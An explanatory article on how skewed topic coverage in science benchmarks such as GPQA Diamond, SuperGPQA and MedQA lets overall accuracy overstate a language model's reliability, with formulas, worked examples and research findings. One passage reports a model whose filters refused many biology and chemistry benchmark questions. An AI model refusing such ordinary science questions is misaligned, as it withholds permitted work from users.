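# How uneven benchmark coverage can make a language model look reliable across a science

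## What does a benchmark score say about a model's knowledge of a science?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what should come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of earlier writing, its training text. Scientists now ask such models to explain a reaction, summarise the research on a species or suggest a material for a job. People usually judge whether the answers are good enough to rely on by the model's score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A tester puts every question to the model, compares the replies with an answer key and publishes the fraction that were right.

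Readers tend to take a benchmark score as a measure of how well the model knows a whole *domain*, meaning the entire scientific field, such as chemistry, in which someone wants to claim the model is reliable. But a benchmark may have hundreds of questions on one part of chemistry and three on another, and its score then mostly reflects the first part. A model can therefore score high and still be weak where a particular user needs it. The evidence is mixed on how often this happens and how much it matters when it does.

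### How GPQA Diamond works

GPQA Diamond, one of the most widely reported science benchmarks, is a set of 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Random guessing scores about 25%. David Rein and colleagues released the parent collection, GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), in November 2023. They paid experts to write questions that a clever outsider could not answer by searching the web. Two other experts in the same field and three non-experts then attempted each question. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, a question entered the Diamond subset only if the experts got it right and no more than one of the three non-experts did. One of GPQA's creators, in a post on an NYU site, adds that a question could still qualify if one of the two experts got it wrong through a clear slip. The whole collection cost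 about $120,000 and took roughly two hours of expert time per question.

Vals AI gives the model a multiple-choice question and asks it to reason step by step, then end with a sentence in a fixed format that names one letter. A short program finds the letter and checks it against the answer key. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the same benchmark, gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so a model that formats its answers badly can score lower than random guessing would.

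Scoring rules like this can affect results more than they appear to. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came with filters that blocked many questions in biology and chemistry. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18% when Vals AI let a weaker model answer the blocked questions, and 55.56% when it counted every refusal as a wrong answer. Vals AI's overall index moved only from 75.14% to 74.92%, presumably because the filters catch few of its tasks, so anyone who looked only at the index would have missed the large drop on science questions.

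Scores on GPQA Diamond have climbed fast. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA appeared, against an expert baseline of 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. In late 2026, the top score in LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a compilation of published results, is 96.4%, which Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached in a run that Epoch AI began on October 13. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent set of runs, and 96.0% in the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The two models are effectively level, since these scores differ by less than the half point that one question is worth.

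Because top scores are already near the maximum, Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its composite index on September 4. The creator who wrote the NYU post expects the Diamond answer key to contain some mistakes, though probably few. A model that scores above the share of questions with correct keyed answers gets some of its points by predicting the question writers' errors.

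### From a score to a claim about a field

Benchmarks usually sort their questions into labelled *categories* by subject, task or skill. The broadest categories in GPQA Diamond are biology, chemistry and physics, and biology has by far the fewest questions. The sorting scheme is called a *taxonomy*. It is often a tree, in which chemistry might branch into organic, inorganic and analytical chemistry, and each of those into narrower topics. A category's *benchmark share* is the fraction of the benchmark's questions it contains.

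*Category accuracy* is the fraction of questions in one category that a model answers correctly. *Overall accuracy* is the fraction it answers correctly across the whole benchmark, so each category counts in proportion to its share of the questions. An *equal-weight average* (or macro-average) is the mean of the category accuracies, so each category counts the same. Suppose a benchmark has 90 questions in one category and 10 in another, and a model answers 81 of the 90 and 5 of the 10 correctly. Its overall accuracy is 86%, but its equal-weight average is 70%, the mean of 90% and 50%.

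Leaderboards generally lead with overall accuracy, and someone who moves from that number to a statement about science reasons roughly like this:

1. The model answered 96% of these questions correctly.
2. These questions represent physics, chemistry and biology.
3. So the model will be right about 96% of the time across physics, chemistry and biology.

Step 1 is an observation, though it depends somewhat on the scoring rule. Step 3 depends on step 2, which is an assumption about sampling. If someone had a list of every question that working scientists ask in these fields and drew 198 at random, elementary statistics would support the conclusion to within a few points. No such list exists, and GPQA was not designed to approximate one. It took questions written by its recruits and kept those on which experts agreed and outsiders failed. This is a sensible way to get hard questions with defensible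 answers, but it excludes easy questions, questions on which experts disagree, and anything that does not fit into four options.

Error bars do not account for topics that a benchmark leaves out. LLM Reference, citing Epoch AI's data, gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for one model that scored 93.2%. A standard error describes how far the score might move with another set of questions from the same source. If that source contained no polymer chemistry, the error bar would be just as narrow.

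A model's score can change a lot when it is given different questions in the same sciences. In December 2025, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, which scored 92% on GPQA, scored 77% on 100 olympiad-style questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and 25% on 60 research-style tasks in the same subjects. The newer GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, scored 60.3% on LifeSciBench and 49.3% on MedChemBench, an internal test, according to OpenAI's table. These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect of changing the questions covered. OpenAI made its olympiad and research questions hard on purpose, discarded some that its own models could already answer, and counted a research task as correct only if the answer earned at least 7 of 10 points on a marking scheme. Difficulty and scoring therefore contribute to the drop along with coverage, and nobody can separate their effects from these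 figures alone. Still, the lower scores make it hard to treat 96% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions as a measure of how well a model knows three sciences.

### Content validity

Educational and psychological testers have worked on this problem for decades. Step 2 assumes what they call *content validity*, which a test has to the degree that its questions represent all the important parts of what it claims to measure. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, illustrate it with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire on the severity of depression. A questionnaire that asked mostly about sleep and appetite and neglected low mood might still predict who gets a diagnosis, but it would be a poor measure of depression. In 1982, Moran compared the real inventory with the nine diagnostic criteria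 then in use and found that it covered six well, two in part, and agitation not at all.

The psychologist Samuel Messick called this defect *construct underrepresentation*. A construct is something a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as depression or knowledge of chemistry. A test underrepresents the construct when it is too narrow to cover important parts of it. Messick called the opposite fault *construct-irrelevant variance*, where something other than the construct affects the score, as the required answer format can in GPQA Diamond. He also argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. On that view, the same score on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions can be good evidence that a model answers hard, self-contained exam questions but weak evidence of how it would do in a chemist's everyday work.

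Construct underrepresentation in a benchmark can be a *coverage gap*, where part of the domain has no questions or too few to support a conclusion. A milder form is *skew*, where a few categories hold most of the questions. A *hidden subgroup*, which is harder to spot, is a set of questions within one category on which accuracy differs sharply from the category's average, making even that average misleading.

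Alaa and colleagues want benchmark makers to test for such faults instead of trusting a benchmark because it looks right. Many medical benchmarks consist of questions from licensing exams. Examiners have refined these exams for human doctors over decades, and studies have compared doctors' scores with their later performance. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for a language model. They propose that hospitals check each benchmark against their own patient records before anyone uses it to rank models.

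They tried this on MedQA, a benchmark of questions from the United States medical licensing exam. To test coverage, they sorted the exam questions and real clinical notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation, and found that MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. To test prediction, they matched each question with ten patient notes that depended on the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions and 28% of the real cases correctly. It scored 29% on cases matched to questions it had got right, so a correct exam answer barely predicted success on the matching cases. Llama 3 scored lower on the exam (54%) but higher on the real cases (48%), and it scored 56% on cases matched to its correct answers.

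The accuracy figures deserve some caution because the real cases came without answer options, GPT-4 often gave no answer to them, and both models are now old. The finding about coverage is less dated because it concerns the exam, not the models. Alaa and colleagues argue that testing models directly on patient records instead of using the exam would still raise the question of validity, because somebody has to choose which records and tasks to include. They add that privacy rules make many hospitals reluctant to share records.

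### How benchmark makers choose their questions

The best evidence on benchmarks beyond MedQA comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of language-model benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those 522 and kept 445. They recorded how each article defined what it was measuring, where its questions came from and how it scored the answers.

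Most of the articles (78.2%) defined their subject, although 47.8% of those definitions were contested. In 61.2% of cases the subject was a composite of several abilities, as it is for any benchmark of a whole science. The reviewers also classified how the benchmark makers chose their questions. Many benchmarks combined methods, so the middle column does not add up to 100%.

| Way of choosing questions | Benchmarks using it at all | Benchmarks using nothing else |
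|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define the range of tasks, then pick questions deliberately within it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keep whatever passes a stated rule | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: take data that is readily available | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: define the range of tasks, then draw at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The two figures for convenience sampling reflect an inconsistency in the paper, which gives 27.0% as the total in one place and as an addition to the 12.3% in another. Convenience sampling is common either way, and Bean and colleagues show how it can mislead. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The competition's writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on these problems would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

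Random sampling would support step 3 most directly, but only about one benchmark in six used it even in part. The rest may still cover their fields well, because makers who know a field can cover its parts deliberately, and may do better than a random sample from an unbalanced pool. Readers of a score need some argument that the makers did this, but only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

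The review has limits that matter especially for science. It covers conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that appeared only in specialist journals or that companies released without peer review. Its classifications also involve judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

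### Three distributions that can differ

An uneven benchmark would do little harm to someone whose own questions were uneven in the same way. To see when it does harm, it helps to distinguish three distributions over the categories of a domain: those of the benchmark's questions, the model's training text and real users' requests. Each may be skewed in its own way.

The mix of questions in a benchmark determines how much each category counts toward the overall accuracy. A model is probably more accurate in categories that people have written more about, because it has more training text to learn from. The accuracy a user sees depends on which categories their requests fall in. A category's *use share* is the fraction of real requests, in a stated use, that fall in it. The use must be stated because a teaching laboratory and a battery manufacturer both do chemistry but ask very different questions.

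Suppose the training text covers small organic molecules heavily and glasses thinly, and the benchmark's writers drew on much the same books and papers. The model is strongest where the benchmark has most of its questions, so its overall accuracy is high. A student of organic chemistry gets roughly the reliability that the score suggested, but a glass chemist gets less. If the writers had deliberately added questions about glasses, the same model would have scored lower, and the student would have found it more reliable than its score suggested.

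Outsiders can usually inspect only the benchmark. Developers seldom publish the make-up of their training text, and most records of what scientists ask are private. Alaa and colleagues point out that medicine is partly an exception, because it has detailed standard vocabularies for diseases, drugs and procedures, and hospital records that show how often each comes up. Few other sciences have a comparable record of their everyday questions, so a laboratory that wants to know how its questions are divided among topics will probably have to count them itself.

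## How can a few large categories raise the overall score?

If a benchmark's makers publish a language model's score in each category, a laboratory that has counted its requests to the model by topic can work out how far the overall accuracy would mislead it.

### The gap formula

For each category, let *w* be its benchmark share, *v* its use share and *a* the model's category accuracy. The benchmark shares add up to 1, and so do the use shares. With Σ standing for a sum over all the categories:

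overall accuracy = Σ *w* × *a*

accuracy in use = Σ *v* × *a*

Accuracy in use is the fraction of the laboratory's own requests that the model gets right. Subtracting it from overall accuracy gives the gap:

gap = Σ (*w* − *v*) × *a*

A positive gap means that the benchmark overstates how well the model will do for this user. Because the differences *w* − *v* add up to zero, subtracting the average category accuracy from every *a* leaves the gap unchanged. The sum then has the form of a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. With *K* categories:

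gap = *K* × covariance of (*w* − *v*) with *a*

A benchmark overstates a model's accuracy on a user's requests when the categories it over-samples, relative to those requests, tend to be the ones the model does well in, and understates it when they tend to be the model's weak ones. Skew alone does not raise the score, because a model that is equally accurate in every category gets the same score on any mix of questions.

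Economists use the same algebra to study industries. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, start from Olley and Pakes's 1996 result: an industry's productivity, with each firm weighted by its market share, equals the plain average over firms plus a covariance between share and productivity. (Their covariance omits the usual division by the number of firms, which is why *K* appears in the formula above and not in theirs.) A large covariance in an industry means that the more productive firms have more of the market, but in a benchmark it may only mean that the question writers had more material on the subjects covered most in the model's training data.

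Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of a sample average equals the covariance between being in the sample and the value measured, divided by the fraction of the population sampled. This is an identity, so it holds however the data were collected. For a survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates a correlation of only −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and having one's answer recorded. That would make a sample of 2.3 million voters no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Similarly, adding thousands of questions to a benchmark in the old proportions shrinks the error bar without narrowing the gap between the benchmark score and the model's accuracy across the whole science.

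### An invented example

All the figures in this table are invented. A chemistry benchmark has four categories, and a laboratory divides its requests equally among them.

| | Benchmark share | Use share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | 70% | 25% | 95% | 85% |
| Inorganic chemistry | 20% | 25% | 85% | 85% |
| Polymers | 8% | 25% | 55% | 80% |
| Glasses | 2% | 25% | 40% | 80% |
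| **Overall accuracy** | | | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| **Accuracy in use** | | | 68.8% | 82.5% |

Model A's overall accuracy is 0.70 × 95 + 0.20 × 85 + 0.08 × 55 + 0.02 × 40 = 88.7%, about 20 points higher than the 68.8% the laboratory gets. When each category's accuracy is measured from the average of the four, organic chemistry accounts for 11.8 points of the gap. Glasses account for another 6.6 because the model is weakest there and only one question in fifty covers them.

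Another laboratory might send 90% of its requests on organic chemistry and 10% on inorganic. Model A would get 94.0% of them right, so the same benchmark would understate its accuracy there by about 5 points. A benchmark can also understate accuracy if its makers concentrate on the hard subjects. If the benchmark's four shares were reversed (2, 8, 20 and 70%), Model A would score 47.7%, well below the 68.8% that the first laboratory would see.

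Model B was tested on the same lopsided benchmark, but its gap is only 2 points because its accuracies are so close together. The gap in either direction can be no larger than the share of questions that would have to change category to match the user's mix, multiplied by the difference between the model's best and worst category accuracies. Here 45% of the questions would have to move, all of them out of organic chemistry, so the gap can be at most 45% of 55 points, or about 25 points, for Model A, and 45% of 5 points, or just over 2, for Model B. If a model's category accuracies all lie within a few points of each other, the mix of questions hardly affects its overall score.

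In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) looked for this pattern in 19 real multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 open models. They grouped each benchmark's questions by how similarly a model responded to them, then removed 5% to 50% of the questions, choosing ones that closely resembled others. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. On PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, it shifted substantially, often by more than chance would explain. That fits the formula, but removing questions also changes which ones remain within each group, so the shifts are not due only to changes in the groups' shares.

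They also propose publishing a number called HARMONY next to each score. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model performs about equally well across a benchmark's parts and no part dominates. It may be useful as a warning of unevenness, but it does not measure the gap. For the invented example, their formula gives about 0.47 for both models, even though one has a gap of 20 points and the other a gap of 2. HARMONY measures each category's distance from the overall score relative to the typical spread of that model's accuracies, so a model with small differences can look as uneven as one with large ones. The formula also does not include use shares.

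### When two models change places

Model A scores 4.2 points higher than Model B on the benchmark but almost 14 points lower in the laboratory, so anyone choosing between them by overall accuracy would pick the worse model for laboratory work.

The laboratory's requests do not have to be spread equally for this to happen. Model A is 10 points better than Model B on organic chemistry, level on inorganic, 25 points worse on polymers and 40 points worse on glasses, so its lead on the benchmark depends on polymers and glasses being rare. If 59% of the laboratory's requests were about organic chemistry, 21% about inorganic, 12% about polymers and 8% about glasses, Model B would already be ahead by 84.0% to 83.7%.

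*SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 26,529 graduate-level questions in 13 disciplines. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall accuracy, 61.82%, but it beat the related model DeepSeek-R1-Zero only in science and engineering and was slightly behind in the other 11 disciplines. It still ranked above R1-Zero overall because science and engineering hold 17,730 of the questions, or 67%. If every discipline counted equally, R1-Zero would rank higher as long as its small leads in 11 disciplines added up to more than its two deficits.

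*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tests this more systematically. The researchers pooled questions from dozens of benchmarks and drew sets of 1,000 in four ways: at random, evenly by subject, and in the proportions of two well-known collections, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. They repeated each draw 100 times and scored 15 open models. On the English questions, a model's average score varied by 3.39 points across the four mixes, and by 4.95 points at most. These differences are modest but large enough to reorder models with similar scores. When a model's ranks were compared between two mixes, they differed by more than chance would explain in 53.3% of cases. When the researchers built a test for an English legal chatbot, the best model changed from Qwen3-Next-80B to the smaller Qwen3-30B. The legal test also required reasoning and free-form answers, so its subject mix may not fully explain the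 change.

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) reweights individual questions in four benchmarks of language and common sense. Scores changed by up to 10%, and a model's rank moved by up to five places out of 14. Some of the weightings come from statistical clusters of questions that no particular user would recognise, so these figures show possible shifts in ranking rather than typical ones.

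### Equal weights are also an assumption

The equal-weight average, which is 68.8% for Model A, is the accuracy a user would get if their requests fell equally often in every category. The example gave the laboratory equal use shares, so its accuracy in use is also 68.8%. For the user who asks mostly about organic chemistry and gets 94.0%, publishing this average instead of the overall accuracy of 88.7% would give a worse estimate.

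Overall accuracy is based on an assumed mix of requests. Ailem and colleagues argue that no mix is right for everyone, because the right mix depends on the application.

The equal-weight average also depends on how people divide the science into categories. Suppose someone splits organic chemistry into three categories and Model A scores 95% in each. With six categories now, the average rises from 68.8% to 77.5%, even though the model and the questions are the same.

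A benchmark of visual perception gives a real case of this. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, divide 2,876 questions about images into seven categories and 21 subcategories. Two of the seven, reading text and interpreting structured images such as charts, hold 70.9% of the questions. They count a question as solved if a model gets it right at least once in three tries. These are the scores of four of the eight models they tested:

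| | Overall | Equal weight, 7 categories | Equal weight, 21 subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 63.9% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.2% | 36.4% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking | 32.4% | 26.2% | 30.0% |

Weighting the seven categories equally lowers all eight models' scores by 0.7 to 6.2 points, but weighting the 21 subcategories equally raises three models above their overall scores, including the top two. Whether the large categories raise GPT-6 Astra's score therefore depends on whether one averages over categories or subcategories. The eight models rank in the same order in all three columns, so neither set of equal weights would have changed anyone's choice of model, even though the benchmark is very skewed.

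Small categories also add noise. Several subcategories in Su and colleagues' benchmark have only ten questions, so one more correct answer in one of them raises the average of the 21 subcategory scores by about half a point, compared with 0.03 points for the overall score.

*AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell how urgently a patient needs care. Giving its four levels of urgency equal weight lowered every model's accuracy and moved some models by up to three places, although the ranking stayed broadly similar. The paper concludes that the pooled score describes the mix of cases in the released benchmark, not the patients a clinic would see.

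Even a more elaborate statistical model requires a choice of weights. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) discusses MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in which some subjects have many more questions than others. One could fit item response theory, which many exam boards use to estimate ability, to all the answers together. The paper warns that a version with a single ability score could be biased towards the subjects with the most questions. It adds that the right weights are hard to determine because the subjects' questions differ so much in their statistical behaviour.

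The difference between overall accuracy and the equal-weight average is still worth computing, because it takes a minute and needs no data on use. A large difference means the model does better in the big categories. A small difference is less informative, because it doesn't show how well the model serves a user who asks only about glasses.

### A category with no questions

Now suppose the laboratory also works on electrochemistry, which the benchmark leaves out, and splits its requests equally among the five subjects.

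The four tested categories contribute (95 + 85 + 55 + 40) ÷ 5 = 55 points to Model A's accuracy in use. Electrochemistry adds 0 points if the model gets every electrochemistry request wrong and 20 if it gets every one right, so accuracy in use is between 55% and 75%. The benchmark score of 88.7% is higher than the model could achieve in this laboratory.

Econometricians call this situation *partial identification*, meaning that the data rule out some values of a quantity but leave more than one possible. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, traces the approach to work that the economist Charles Manski began publishing in 1989. Researchers had usually treated a quantity as either determined by their data or not. Manski proposed finding all the values that fit the data.

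The simplest case in Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, is a survey in which some people's answers are missing. Applied to a benchmark, the result is:

lowest possible accuracy = accuracy on tested requests × share of requests in tested categories

highest possible accuracy = the lowest + share of requests in untested categories

For Model A, the lowest value is 68.75% × 0.8 = 55%, and the highest is 75%. The width of this range, 20 points, equals the untested categories' share of use. Adding ten thousand questions in the other four categories would make the estimates of both ends more precise, but it would not bring them closer together. This is why Manski separates identification from ordinary statistical error, which shrinks as data accumulate.

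A survey taker who draws people at random can count how many failed to answer, but a benchmark doesn't record how often users ask about the subjects it omits, so the laboratory has to supply that figure. If it knew only that electrochemistry made up between 10% and 30% of its requests, with the rest split equally, the range would widen to 48–78%.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If we assume that the model does as well in electrochemistry as it does on average in the other subjects, the range becomes a single figure of 68.8%. Survey researchers often make this kind of assumption, and Manski points out that the data can never refute it because the relevant answers are missing. A weaker assumption, that electrochemistry falls somewhere between the model's worst and best tested categories, gives a range of 63% to 74%. Both results are subject to Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, which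 holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

Even poor evidence about the missing part is usually better than none. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) describes an experiment with partly simulated customer-service data, in which rough estimates from language models narrowed such ranges by about 89% on average. A laboratory can get evidence more directly by writing some electrochemistry questions. With 50 typical questions, the usual 95% margin of error on the model's electrochemistry score is at most 14 points either way. Since electrochemistry makes up a fifth of the laboratory's requests, the uncertainty it adds to accuracy in use falls from 10 points either way to less than 3.

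### Accuracy within a category

The derivation makes three assumptions that a real laboratory would have to check. It treats category accuracies as exact, but 20 questions give only a rough estimate of a category's accuracy. It puts each question in one category, whereas the taxonomy in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* lets a question have several subject labels. It also counts every error equally, though one wrong answer about a toxic gas may matter more than a hundred wrong answers about nomenclature.

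The assumption that matters most is that a model's accuracy within a category is the same on the laboratory's requests as on the benchmark's questions. If it is not, the gap has a second part. With *a*′ for accuracy on the real requests in a category:

gap = Σ (*w* − *v*) × *a* + Σ *v* × (*a* − *a*′)

The first sum is the effect of the question mix, and anyone with the shares and category scores can correct for it. The second is the change within categories, which correcting the shares does not remove. It could be large where a category contains a hidden subgroup that users ask about more often than the benchmark's writers did, or where real requests are harder. GPT-4 was much less accurate on real patient cases than on the matching medical exam questions, and most of that drop is probably a change within categories.

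In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) describe the same difficulty in general terms. When text in use differs from the text in a test, researchers can observe only some of the differences, and the established corrections deal only with those. Their remedy resembles Manski's. They assume a limit on how strongly the unobserved differences affect performance and derive from it a bound on how badly the model could do.

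The second sum can be large enough to reverse the direction of the error. For the laboratory that asks mostly about organic chemistry, Model A's benchmark score of 88.7% seemed to understate its accuracy in use, which was calculated as 94.0%. But if the model gets 80% of that laboratory's organic requests right instead of 95%, its accuracy in use is 80.5%, and the benchmark overstates it by about 8 points.

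## How unevenly are science benchmarks filled, and why?

Anyone who wants to apply the gap formula to a real benchmark needs its category shares, and for three well-known ones the counts are public. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, counted 93 chemistry questions, 86 physics questions and 19 biology questions in GPQA Diamond. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 experts wrote after models had come close to full marks on older tests. Its shares by subject appear in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), a paper in *Nature* by the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and the question writers. *SuperGPQA* gives a count for each of its fields. In rounded figures:

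| | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | none | 41% | 10% |
| Physics | 43% | 9% | 11% |
| Chemistry | 47% | 7% | 7% |
| Biology and medicine | 10% (biology only) | 11% | 15% |
| Computer science | none | 10% | 3% |
| Engineering | none | 4% | 27% |
| Everything else | none | 18% | 28% |

Chemistry makes up almost half of GPQA Diamond and 7% of each of the other benchmarks, so the same weakness in chemistry would lower a model's score far more on GPQA Diamond.

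Only 19 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are on biology, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well a model does in that subject. A model that answers 191 questions correctly scores 96.5%. If all seven of its errors were in biology, it would have only 12 biology questions right, or 63%. There is no sign that any leading model has this pattern, but the overall score isn't enough to rule it out.

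Balachandran and colleagues found that the reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology. The researchers suggest that many of the physics problems break down into simple mathematical steps, while the others depend more on knowledge of the field. Even so, the mix of questions raised these models' overall scores only slightly, partly because the largest category, chemistry, was one of their weak subjects. Physics holds 43% of the questions instead of a third, so if physics is 25 points ahead of both other subjects, overall accuracy is only 2.5 points above the equal-weight average.

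### How evenly SuperGPQA covers 285 subfields

SuperGPQA's makers wanted to cover fields that other benchmarks neglect, such as agriculture and light industry. They divided knowledge into 13 disciplines, 72 fields and 285 subfields, and set a minimum of 50 questions for each subfield. This prevents the worst kind of coverage gap, where a listed subfield has few or no questions. If they had stopped at 50 questions per subfield, the benchmark would have 14,250 questions and be perfectly even by subfield.

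SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions, and 77.2% of them are in science, engineering and medicine. Within science, physics has 2,845 questions and mathematics has 2,622, while physical oceanography and systems science have 50 each. Physics is bigger partly because it has more subfields, but subfields also differ in size. Chemistry's seven subfields average about 250 questions, compared with 93 per subfield across the whole benchmark.

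According to *SuperGPQA*, its uneven coverage was not planned. The makers collected a similar number of reference books for every subfield, but the scientific and technical books yielded more questions that passed their checks for quality and difficulty. They defend the imbalance by saying that the benchmark is meant to test the limits of complex reasoning. Two-thirds of the science questions require calculation or formal reasoning, compared with fewer than 1% of those on literature and the arts.

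The paper also reports each model's average over questions, subfields, fields and disciplines, which shows the effect of the skew. DeepSeek-R1's four averages all lie between 60.0% and 62.6%, so the weighting hardly matters for that model. But it reverses the ranking of OpenAI's o3-mini (on its high setting) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o3-mini leads by 55.2% to 48.2% when scores are averaged over questions, while Claude leads by 53.2% to 48.3% when they are averaged over disciplines. The question average favours o3-mini because it was strong in science and engineering and much weaker in history, literature and law.

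### Where the questions come from

Good questions take a lot of work to write, so benchmark makers often start from ones that already exist. SuperGPQA's experts looked first for worked examples in textbooks, then for calculation and reasoning problems with solutions on websites. Subjects with a long tradition of problem books have plenty of both. *ScienceArena* (2026) takes its questions from science olympiads, including the international physics and chemistry papers of July 2026. It concentrates on the theory papers because other testers can reproduce those results, and it leaves out the laboratory rounds. It also doesn't cover sciences that have no olympiad.

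Benchmarks built from research papers are also uneven. For *SciDocBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 124 questions about 116 publicly accessible papers, many from open archives and databases such as bioRxiv and PubMed. They acknowledge that the benchmark leans towards computer science, mathematics and selected natural and biomedical sciences, and that it covers several engineering fields too little. This is probably partly because some disciplines put far more of their work in open archives than others do.

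When experts write new questions, they write about what they know. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI built the olympiad-style and research-style questions on which GPT-5.2 did much worse than on GPQA. For the research set, 45 scientists wrote tasks from their own specialities, each meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours. The 60 published tasks are split equally among physics, chemistry and biology, but the 20 chemistry tasks can only reflect the interests of the chemists who took part, and different chemists would have produced a different test. One task is about a new electrically conducting polymer, for example, and another is about modifying a family of pigments called phthalocyanines.

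Contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. In an open call like this, the mix of subjects depends largely on who responds. The 41% share for mathematics is also partly deliberate, since the organisers chose to emphasise hard mathematics as a test of reasoning useful in many fields.

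Subjects with short, definite answers have a further advantage because a program can mark them. Wang and colleagues say their olympiad set has more physics and chemistry than biology because questions that end in a number or a formula are easier to write in those subjects. Their research set didn't need such answers, because a language model marks it against a ten-point scheme, so it could be split equally among subjects. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't allow open-ended questions. It covers ecology, but it couldn't include a conservation biologist's question about which of several threats a nature reserve should tackle first.

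Programs can generate some benchmark questions without a human writer. Five of the eight benchmarks that Balachandran and colleagues used come from programs that produce both the problem and its solution. One generates mazes with questions about how many turns a path takes, and another generates descriptions of where some objects lie with questions about the rest. Each supplied 1,500 questions, compared with the 198 in GPQA Diamond. Once such a program exists, a thousand more questions cost almost nothing, whereas the parent GPQA collection cost roughly $270 per question. Balachandran and colleagues score every benchmark separately, so the large ones don't distort the results. If they had pooled all the questions, GPQA Diamond would have made up less than 2% of the total. A program can also turn a database of molecules into thousands of near-identical chemistry questions, and ChemBench, a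 widely used chemistry benchmark, includes many questions of this kind.

### Finding gaps that subject labels miss

You can't tell from a label such as "chemistry" which topics the questions under it cover. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, look for missing topics by examining a model's internal activity as it processes a benchmark. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, simpler network that learns to reconstruct this activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. This restriction tends to make each feature respond to one recognisable idea, which the researchers call a concept. Another language model reads passages that strongly activate a concept and writes a short label for it.

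With this dictionary of concepts in hand, the method, which they call Competency Gaps, works as follows:

1. The model reads each question, and the autoencoder records how strongly every concept is active on each token (a word or part of a word).
2. For each concept, a program averages the activation over the question's tokens, so that long questions don't count for more than short ones.
3. It adds up these averages over all the questions in the benchmark and divides by the total for the average concept.
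4. For a group of benchmarks, it takes the mean of the results, with each benchmark counting equally.

In symbols, if *s*(*c*) is the total activation of concept *c* over a benchmark and there are *K* concepts:

coverage of *c* = *s*(*c*) ÷ [(1 ÷ *K*) × Σ *s*]

A coverage of 1 means that the benchmark activates the concept as much as it activates the average concept. The researchers call a concept missing if its coverage is practically zero.

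The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with a dictionary of about 65,000 concepts, and ten general benchmarks on factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias. Most concepts had little coverage, and a few had a great deal. The best-covered concepts included English Premier League football, especially the Manchester clubs, and the marker for a new topic or conversation. Concepts about the assistant itself, such as keeping professional boundaries in role-play, were near the bottom. The ten benchmarks together missed 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary, including regulatory compliance and an assistant's need to explain its limitations.

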